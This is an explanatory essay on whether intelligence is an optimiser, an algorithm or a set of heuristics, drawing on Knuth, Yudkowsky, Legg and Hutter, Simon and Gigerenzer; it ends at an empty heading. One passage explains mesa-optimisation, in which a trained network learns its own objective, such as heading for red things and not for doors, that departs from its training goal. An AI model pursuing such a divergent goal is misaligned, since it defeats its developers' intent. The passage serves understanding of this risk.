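# Is an intelligence an optimiser, or only an algorithm or a set of tools and behaviours?

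## What it means to call something an optimiser, an algorithm or a set of tools

People who study minds and machines disagree about what an intelligence is. Some define it as an optimiser, a system that brings about outcomes scoring high on some objective, as a strong chess player brings about wins. Others say that a mind or an AI system is only an algorithm, or that it is a collection of tools and habits, each good for its own job, and that calling it an optimiser adds nothing or misleads. It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is about the world and how much is about words until the terms are defined.

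Whether an AI system is an optimiser or a set of behaviours affects what people should expect it to do. An optimiser should find another way to reach its target when something blocks the first, while a set of behaviours may not. The answer also affects whether being "only an algorithm" is a reason to doubt that a system has a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that "it's just doing matrix multiplication" does not obviously compete with a psychological explanation, since most people accept both neural and psychological explanations of human behaviour. The dispute is harder when it concerns consciousness. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes a split between those who think the right computations are enough for consciousness and those who think it needs biology.

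### Procedures, policies and scores

An algorithm is a definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs step by step, such as the school method for long multiplication. Computer scientists have not agreed on a much more precise definition, according to *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Donald Knuth gave a well-known list of five features: an algorithm stops after finitely many steps, specifies each step exactly, has zero or more inputs, has zero or more outputs, and uses operations basic enough for a person to do with pencil and paper. Yuri Gurevich's later definition does not require an algorithm to stop, so it can include the control program of a heating system, which runs until someone switches it off.

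Some definitions of an algorithm also name a goal. William Rapaport defines an algorithm as a procedure that an executor follows to accomplish a goal G, and that ends with G accomplished. Hill's *What an Algorithm Is* (2016) also includes a goal, along with preconditions. The goal in these definitions is the job the procedure does, so an algorithm can have a goal without being an optimiser. It need not contain a description of the job, measure how far it is from finishing, or correct itself if something knocks it off course. Stephen Kleene came a little closer to describing an optimiser by requiring the instructions to detect when they have reached the solution and halt, but this is far less than ranking outcomes from worse to better.

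An objective function is a rule that ranks possible outcomes by giving each one a score. Economists and philosophers call it a utility function when it represents an agent's preferences. A system performs search when it generates several candidate outputs or plans, scores them and chooses by the score. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as "brake when the car ahead brakes", that works in a limited range of cases and computes no overall score. People who describe an intelligence as a set of tools mean that it consists of many heuristics and special-purpose routines, which circumstances trigger one after another, with no single score governing them all.

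A policy is the complete mapping from what a system has observed to what it does next. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) represents it as a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible next action. A policy does not specify how the system arrives at an action. The system might look the action up in a table or search for an hour, but the policy is the same if the resulting actions are the same.

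### Two programs for the square root of two

For example, suppose a program has to output the square root of two. One way is to choose an objective function that is lowest at the right answer, such as (x² − 2)², and repeatedly adjust x to lower its value. (Putting a minus sign in front turns the function into a score to maximise.) The slope of this function at any x is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with the guess x = 1, multiplies the slope there by a step size of 0.05, subtracts the result from x, and repeats. This method is called gradient descent.

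| Step | Estimate x | Score (x² − 2)² | Slope 4x(x² − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3136 | −2.688 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 0.0481 | −1.171 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 0.0036 | −0.333 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 0.0002 | −0.074 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 0.000007 | −0.015 |

Near the answer, each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error. After eight steps, the estimate is 1.41421 to five decimal places.

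The other program has one line. It returns the stored number 1.41421.

Both programs are algorithms by Knuth's criteria, which allow a procedure to have no inputs. They always give the same output, so they have the same policy. But they behave differently if someone overwrites the number in memory with 2 halfway through the run. The one-line program returns 2, while the gradient program computes a slope of 16 at x = 2, subtracts 0.8 to reach 1.2, and continues to 1.41421 as before. They also differ when someone wants a different root. Changing the 2 in the objective to a 3 makes the gradient program return 1.73205, but someone who already knows the answer has to write it into the one-line program.

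The gradient program's tendency has limits. Overwrite the estimate with 3 and the program heads for −1.41421, the other root. Overwrite it with 4 and the steps grow larger and larger until the numbers overflow. Still, within a fair range of starting points it moves towards a target and the one-line program does not, and this is roughly what people mean when they call the one an optimiser and deny it of the other. (Writers who have tried to make "moves towards a target" exact disagree about how much it lets in.)

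The gradient program is both an optimiser and an algorithm, so showing that a system is an algorithm does not show that it isn't an optimiser.

### Training and the trained network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and it is easy to mistake a property of the process that trains a network for a property of the network itself. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Engineers choose an objective function, typically a measure of error on a body of examples, and a training program adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Training is a clear example of optimisation, like the square-root calculation but with billions of numbers in place of one x.

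Training a network by optimisation does not show that the finished network is an optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. On their definition, which is stricter than the one this section began with, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. They count gradient-based training as search, although it follows a slope and need not compare separate candidates. Whether a system is an optimiser depends, for them, on the algorithm it runs and not on its outward behaviour, so an optimiser is by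 definition a kind of algorithm.

An image classifier, like the bottle cap, is usually not an optimiser. Training reduced its errors, but the trained network only passes a picture through its layers and outputs a label. A network could also learn to plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and picking the best. Then both the training process and the network would be optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the base optimiser and the second the mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being Greek for "below").

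A training process and the program it produces might also have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things would do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. They also offer evolution as a loose analogy. It selected organisms for leaving descendants, and it produced both plants, which on their account only carry out heuristics, and people, who make their own plans and sometimes plan not to have children.

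Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) accepts this description of the training but objects to the conclusion some draw from it, that a language model is just a next-token predictor. The later paper by Grzankowski and colleagues gives the clearest reason: continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. "Next-token prediction" describes the training task. It leaves almost entirely open what procedure the weights came to encode for doing that task, and so whether that procedure includes any search.

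### Four cases

Four systems, from very simple to very complicated, will serve as test cases for the arguments that follow.

Mergesort orders a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half the same way, and merging the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It reliably produces an ordered list, but never scores how well ordered the list is. If someone swaps two different items in a sorted half before the merge, they will still be in the wrong order in the final list. A cruder routine, which sweeps through the list swapping neighbours that are out of order until a full sweep finds none, would usually correct the error. The term "sorting routine" therefore covers programs that differ in much the same way as the two square-root programs.

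A **thermostat** heats the room when the temperature falls below a setting. If someone opens a window, it steers the temperature back, but it does this by following a single rule, without comparing options. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it the simplest artefact that one could sensibly describe in terms of beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

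A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end and plays the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. This is search with an explicit objective, so it fits even the strict definition of an optimiser. The program also contains many tools. Its scoring rule is often a bundle of heuristics, such as counting a queen as worth about nine pawns, and many programs play their opening moves from a stored book, just as the one-line program returns its stored number.

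A **language-model agent** is a language model inside other software that lets it act, such as a coding assistant that finds and fixes a fault across a whole codebase. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", which controls what the model sees and which actions it may take, carries out those actions, stores the state of the work, and checks results. Unlike a single call to the model or a fixed script, the agent runs in a closed loop in which it acts, observes what happened, and chooses its next action accordingly.

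Agents are the hard case because their tasks are given in ordinary language and their code need not contain a score. The answer also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An agent that runs tests, reads the failures, edits the code and tries again may home in on working code even if the model does nothing resembling search within any single call. In that case, the model and harness together would do the steering, and the model alone might not count as an optimiser.

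### Three questions

Much of the quarrel runs together questions that have separate answers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pulled two of them apart in the related case of beliefs and wants. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone to understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. He called the ascription most straightforward for simple machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure people hardly know. The same separation works for "optimiser", and the dispute about intelligence adds one more question:

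- Is the description true of the system?
- Does it predict or explain more than the mechanism does?
- Does it set intelligence apart from other algorithms?

A description can be true without helping much with prediction. A thermostat keeps the room near the set temperature, but anyone who already knows its one rule learns nothing more from being told this.

The reverse can happen too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, included a policy network that could choose strong moves straight from the position, without the program's look-ahead search. Whether that network is an optimiser in the strict sense depends on how its weights produce a move. But Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line and lets an opponent predict a good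 deal about its play. McCarthy had similarly argued that even when a program's complete text is available, simulating it might be a billion times too slow to be useful, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about its behaviour.

A car's route planner searches through possible routes and scores them by travel time. This makes it an optimiser, and describing it as one predicts its choices well, but few people would call it a mind. Someone can accept all of that, agree that people and capable AI systems optimise too, and still deny that optimising is what makes them intelligent.

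We must judge the rival descriptions by the same questions. The program in each of the four cases is an algorithm, so calling it one doesn't distinguish the chess program from the sorting routine. Calling a system a set of tools is more informative, but a list of the tools it has used so far is a poor guide to what it will do in a situation that none of them seems to fit.

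## The view that intelligence is efficient optimisation across many domains

Knowing what a system is trying to achieve can be a good guide to what it will do in a new situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, based a definition of intelligence on this. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to foresee either man's moves. For both players, he can only guess the move he would make himself. But he confidently expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. That expectation is what he means by believing that Kasparov is the better player.

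Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict that it will reach the airport, and his prediction would be the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. Most forecasts require following the steps in between. To predict where billiard balls will stop, for example, one normally has to follow every collision, as Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* (2008). To predict where the driver will end up, it is enough to know where the driver wants to go and is competent to get there. Yudkowsky calls a process that people can predict in this way an optimisation process. Natural selection is one, and intelligence is a narrower kind.

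### Optimisation power in bits

To measure the strength of an optimisation process, Yudkowsky needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, according to the preferences of the process, and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If there are finitely many, counting will do. Take the outcome that occurred, count the outcomes that rank at least as high (including that one), and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would do as well. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share:

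optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a system achieves the fourth best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Four outcomes, including that one, are at least as good, and 4/1,024 is 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, so the system has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power.

| Rank achieved, out of 1,024 | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
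| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 4th | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| 32nd | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024th | 1 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits means a share of about one in a million. The measure uses a logarithm because the shares get extremely small. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms are vehicles of any kind. The measure uses only a ranking, so it can compare systems with quite different goals.

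A single good result may be luck. Someone who picks at random from the 1,024 outcomes gets about 1.4 bits on average, and has one chance in 256 of getting 8 or more. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's fuller statement of the idea, pointed out that an unlikely result can even be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there is no optimiser, although chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times.

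The words "equally likely" also matter, because the score depends on the probabilities assigned to the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Suppose that on mild days a room has an even chance of staying at 20 degrees with the heating off. A thermostat that keeps it at 20 degrees then gets one bit. In January, the chance without heating might be only 1 in 1,024, in which case the thermostat gets ten bits for the same temperature.

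Bits measure how rare a result is, not how hard the problem is. A reader called Toby made this point in reply to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts. Suppose one task is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. A second task is to write ten million digits that make a pleasant song when played as a music file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet a few lines of code can do the first task and writing a song takes much more. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person immediately sees the short program that solves it. A system that could only submit random strings to a tester would find the first task harder. This is true of blind search, but most intelligent systems can use the structure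 of a problem. Yudkowsky accepts that the human sense of what is impressive is more complicated than a count of bits.

### Why "cross-domain" and why "efficient"

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he doesn't equate it with optimisation power in a single domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a lot of optimisation power, but only in chess.

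Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can build what the other does, so neither is cross-domain. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue is also excluded, because it represented nothing except chess. Yudkowsky observes that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table with very little optimisation, and Deep Blue could not have resisted. Yudkowsky wants a definition that gives credit for such shortcuts. He doesn't require a mind to do well in every possible world, since most possible worlds have no order to exploit. People do well in a broad class of fairly simple and lawful worlds, so being cross-domain is a matter of degree.

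The word "efficient" is meant to exclude natural selection, which also optimises across many domains. Natural selection can act on anything that affects how many descendants an organism leaves, through any chain of causes, and it produced the bee, the beaver and the engineer. But it works by running trials on actual living things over very long periods. Yudkowsky thinks that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology. He therefore suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, which makes evolution a powerful but unintelligent optimiser.

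Neither efficiency nor breadth across domains is enough alone. Of the two programs for the square root of two described earlier, one descends a slope to the answer and the other returns a stored number. Both give the same result, but the second is faster and so more efficient. Judged by efficiency alone, it would be the more intelligent of the two. The definition rules this out only because it also requires optimisation across many domains, and the second program can do nothing else.

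### The Legg–Hutter measure

"Cross-domain" is still vague, because it doesn't settle which domains count or how much. A year earlier, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a definition that does. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

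Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, represented only by its policy, or how it would act after any history of events.
- **μ** is an environment. It gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history, a reward being a number for how well things are going.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
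- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments that respect the limit on reward.
- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

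One of their sample environments is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. A machine that can only output "one" would play optimally with fair coins but badly with heavily biased ones. An intelligent player would notice the bias and change its guess. This is why the formula adds up performance over many environments.

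To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. A specialist scores a perfect 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one, so its total is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A crude learner scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, so its total is 0.5 × 2⁻³, or 0.0625, which is 64 times as high.

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue. They compare it with a basic program that records which actions have brought reward after which observations, then takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The basic program has a higher Υ because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess. Planning ahead raises the score further. In another example environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward,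 or climb for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. A program that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random climbs, while one that maximises the sum of its next two rewards learns to climb.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because intelligent people apply the razor, so a measure of intelligence should reward its use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

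The weights have odd consequences. Very short programs dominate the sum, so Υ depends mostly on performance in tiny artificial worlds. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people, whose brains specialise in handling human senses, would score well against some learning algorithms. Changing the reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher. No program can compute K exactly, so it isn't straightforward to build a practical test from the definition, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

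Yudkowsky lists Legg and Hutter's definition among those closest to his own. All three authors judge a system by its results across a wide range of situations. But Yudkowsky ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences, which an observer may have to infer, whereas Legg and Hutter use a reward that the environment provides.

They also disagree about efficiency. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think its smaller brain made it more intelligent. Their measure ignores computing time and memory, though it does favour agents that learn quickly from little data. François Chollet later made efficiency at learning new skills the core of a rival measure.

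### Hanson's objection to dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the efficiency clause as soon as Yudkowsky proposed it. He said that dividing by the resources used makes little sense, and suggested borrowing the production function from economics, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. A bakery's output depends on its flour, ovens and staff, and an economist can ask how much more bread one more oven would yield. For a mind, the inputs might include memory, computing time and data. Hanson acknowledged that it would be hard to decide which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". He thought that even the similar research on people, which studies how output on different tasks varies with IQ, was difficult.

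Yudkowsky's reply in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* is partly a defence, pointing out that the extra output from one more unit of input is also a division. Economists can add up flour and ovens because both have market prices, but someone has to work out what things are worth before they can have prices, and an intelligence has to do this for itself as part of its work. Information is also hard to measure, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He adds that intelligent systems often succeed by cutting out steps that the existing production process takes for granted.

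He concedes a weakness in the ratio itself. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetical operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal, but he suspects that the second is much better designed. The arithmetic of blind guessing supports him. Reaching 80 bits by guessing takes on average about 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many guesses as reaching 40, whereas the second mind needed only twice as many operations as the first.

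The ratio goes wrong in even simpler cases. When there are very many possible outcomes, one random guess scores about 1.4 bits on average, and the best of a thousand guesses scores about 10.8. That is 1.4 bits per guess against 0.011, so by this measure a system that guesses once and stops is over a hundred times as intelligent as one that takes the best of a thousand guesses.

Yudkowsky calls the division "handwaving" and instead uses a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This still ranks engineers above evolution. But it cannot rank a system against a rival that needs more data and less computing time, and it does not assign a number to intelligence. Hanson was right about the formula, but his own proposal does not yet identify which features are the intelligence, which is the hardest part.

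### Minds that cannot act or only advise

Yudkowsky's readers also objected to his defining intelligence in terms of steering the future. One asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody were there to move its pieces. Another imagined a vastly intelligent machine with sensors and a power supply but no arms, no internet connection and nobody to talk to. This machine would steer nothing, so the definition seems to imply that it is unintelligent.

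A third reader asked in reply how anyone could then tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that without a goal that it actively pursues, an agent's intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But this only concerns how we detect intelligence. A chess computer runs the same program after someone unplugs its screen, and it would be strange if that made it less intelligent. The better answer is that the definition concerns an ability, meaning what the system would achieve if it had the means. The Legg–Hutter formula already works this way, since it adds up how well an agent would do in environments that it may never meet.

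Suppose a machine adviser talks to a user for a while, works out what the user wants, and recommends a nearly ideal plan. It is plainly intelligent, but it doesn't seem to be steering towards any target of its own. The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* can be used to answer this, because it applies to plans as well as outcomes. It takes the share of all possible plans that would serve a given set of preferences at least as well as the recommended one, and those preferences can be the user's. But if this rescues the definition, calling something intelligent implies less about it, because a system can be very good at optimising for whatever ranking someone supplies without having any lasting goal of its own.

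### Intelligence and power

Hanson also asked what distinguishes intelligence, on this definition, from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. He had already raised a broader worry that any behaviour might be optimal under some ranking. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel returned to the problem of power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would count as the most intelligent person who ever lived.

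Such leaders may be clever, but Patel thinks their power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, though a country with many inventors like him became very powerful. Developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill of that kind doesn't correlate strongly with power either. So he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

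A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* suggested that wealth lies outside the agent and intelligence inside it, so moving the agent to a new environment changes its wealth but not its intelligence. This distinction works for Stalin's army, but another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, and because the password is in his head, it would count as intelligence by this test.

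The "cross-domain" qualifier rules out the password, which works only at one bank, and answers much of Patel's objection. A dictator's record shows what one person achieved in one environment, with a state at his command. The Legg–Hutter formula would add up his performance over all computable environments, and nobody would obey him in almost all of them. But Stalin was a cobbler's son who had to win his office first. Skill at winning office is an ability to achieve goals, so a definition of intelligence ought to count it to some extent.

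Patel has shown that observed success is a poor measure of intelligence unless one holds resources fixed, and an office such as the presidency is a resource. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "efficient", which Yudkowsky couldn't quantify. His partial ordering can compare two people who hold the same office, but not a president and a physicist.

Readers also disputed Patel's forecast about AI, which is a separate matter. One commenter on Patel's blog argued that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and risk tolerance also matter. Someone replying to a copy of the post on another forum argued that human power depends on combining different people's abilities. One AI running as thousands of cooperating copies might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's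 social sense, if its training gave it both. But the definition doesn't guarantee that an AI that becomes excellent at coding will also become good at winning trust.

### What could be inside

The definition implies very little about how an intelligent system works. Legg and Hutter explicitly place no limits on an agent's internal workings. They discuss an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who described a machine that passes a conversation test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They answer that if a machine succeeds in a wide enough range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Yudkowsky could object to the resources needed to build and store the table, but that objection doesn't require the machine to search or to contain a score.

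AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, has the highest possible Υ, and it does search. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer could run it. For agents that computers can run, the formula depends only on the policy, so two agents with the same policy get the same Υ even if only one of them plans.

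A fixed procedure can also be an optimiser. Yudkowsky counts a program that plays provably perfect draughts as the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, and thinks it doesn't matter that the program is deterministic. His definition is therefore much looser than that of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires internal search. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a system made of a million heuristics, none of which represents an overall goal, would count as intelligent if together they reached difficult targets in many domains using a reasonable amount of resources.

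## The view that intelligence is a collection of tools and habits

Some researchers think that people, animals and AI systems resemble a system of a million heuristics. In their view, many separate tools and habits can together look like one agent pursuing one end. This conflicts with the idea that an intelligent system must contain an optimiser.

### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, developed an early version of this view in the 1950s. Economists usually described a rational person as someone who surveys every option, estimates the probability and value of each consequence, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon thought that real minds have neither the time nor the knowledge for this. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the example of chess,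 where a best move exists but nobody can calculate it in a reasonable time. Simon proposed that people instead "satisfice", which means that they set a standard for what is good enough, look at the options one after another, and take the first that meets it.

Suppose someone selling a car decides to accept the first offer of at least £5,000, and the offers, in order, would be £4,200, £4,700, £5,100 and £5,900. The seller takes the third and never hears the fourth. To do better on purpose, the seller would have to estimate what offers were still to come, how likely each was, and what they would lose by waiting. The seller's rule, an example of satisficing, needs only one comparison per offer. The seller still has to know that more money is better, but doesn't look for the best offer.

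Simon also thought that a simple rule can succeed if it suits its environment. A dog can catch a Frisbee without calculating its flight. It runs so that it always sees the Frisbee at the same angle, which leads it to the Frisbee. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), bats, birds and dragonflies pursue their prey in the same way.

### Parts without a planner

Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, applied the idea to the whole mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as many small "agents", each too simple to be intelligent. When a child makes a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder mostly switches on other agents, which find a block, grasp it and put it on top. Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Minsky thought intelligence comes from the variety of these agents, not from any single principle.

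The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on similar lines. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he describes Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices collecting drinks cans. Its modules did not send each other messages. The arm moved the hand until a can was between the fingers, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam there. The arm then drew back because the hand was holding something. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself. No part of the robot contained a plan for collecting cans. But Herbert did only one job, and engineers had chosen its reflexes so that together they would do that job.

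Evolution also selects reflexes, and from this the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides concluded that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not fitness-maximisers. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced in each animal a set of adaptations, such as hunger, fear and a taste for sweet things. These go on working even where they no longer help. Someone who puts a calorie-free sweetener in coffee is satisfying a taste that evolved because sugar contains energy.

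This rules out the objective that natural selection optimised for as the single one people pursue. People may still have objectives, since one of their adaptations may be an ability to plan towards goals of their own.

### Hamburg or Cologne?

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned the idea into programs they could test. Todd and Gigerenzer call the mind an "adaptive toolbox", and compare it to the kit of a mechanic who reaches for a particular wrench or gauge instead of hitting everything with a large hammer. Each heuristic in the toolbox combines rules for where to look for information, when to stop looking, and how to decide.

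The best-known of these heuristics is take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person has heard of only one of the cities, the heuristic picks that one. If they have heard of both, it goes through a list of yes-or-no cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue gives the right answer when only one city has the feature. For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top division, that city is the larger in 87% of cases. The heuristic stops at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities and ignores the rest.

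Here is how it chooses between Hamburg and Cologne, for someone who knows the facts about both:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | continue |
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | yes | yes | continue |
| Top-division football team | 0.87 | yes | yes | continue |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | continue |
| Capital of a federal state | 0.77 | yes | no | choose Hamburg |

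This is correct, as Hamburg had about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne about 950,000. Four cues remain unused, and one of them favours Cologne, whose car licence plates begin with a single letter, usually a sign of a larger city. Someone who counted the features in each city's favour would find five for each and would have to guess.

### The contests with multiple regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein then asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest methods that would do better. One was multiple regression, which optimises in the ordinary sense. It gives every cue a weight and sets the weights so that the weighted sums fit the known populations as closely as possible.

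The contest covered the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated 500 people at each of 504 levels of knowledge, from recognising no city to knowing every cue for every city. Averaged over all levels, take-the-best chose correctly 65.8% of the time and multiple regression 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while regression used all 20. Regression also had an advantage over the other methods because its weights were set using the true populations.

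Two other methods with weighted sums scored only about 62%, mostly because they sometimes chose a city that the simulated person had never heard of over one the person recognised, not because of how they combined the cues. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them always choose the recognised city, the difference disappeared.

A tie on one set of cities might be a coincidence. Todd and Gigerenzer report averages for 20 sets of data, and they measured each method on new data as well as on the data used to set it up.

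| Method | Cues used | Correct on old data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue, tried in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression does best on the old data but loses nine points on the new data. It has so many weights to adjust that it fits accidents of the sample as well as real patterns, which is called overfitting. Take-the-best has less to adjust, so it loses only four points. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* that a common assumption, that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy, misleads psychologists into looking for optimising models of the mind. The comparison with regression supports them, but it doesn't show that heuristics beat optimisation in general. Todd and Gigerenzer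 say that their heuristics did "nearly as well" as much more complex Bayesian methods, so the best optimising methods were still slightly ahead.

The contests also can't show that a mind using take-the-best has no score. A program could give the nine cues weights of 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1, add up the weights of the features each city has, and pick the city with the higher total. Each weight is greater than the sum of all the later ones, so the first cue that separates the cities always determines the choice. For any two recognised cities, this program therefore makes the same choices as take-the-best, even though it maximises a total and take-the-best never computes one.

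To tell them apart, psychologists have to watch how people gather information. Someone using take-the-best should check one cue for both cities before going on to the next, while someone adding up totals should tend to finish one city first. Todd and Gigerenzer found signs of the first pattern, especially when people were short of time. But people varied a lot, and many seemed to use more complex strategies. The evidence is better for the simple rule of choosing what one recognises. People followed it in 92% of their choices even after learning facts that pointed the other way.

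### Reward and habit in trained networks

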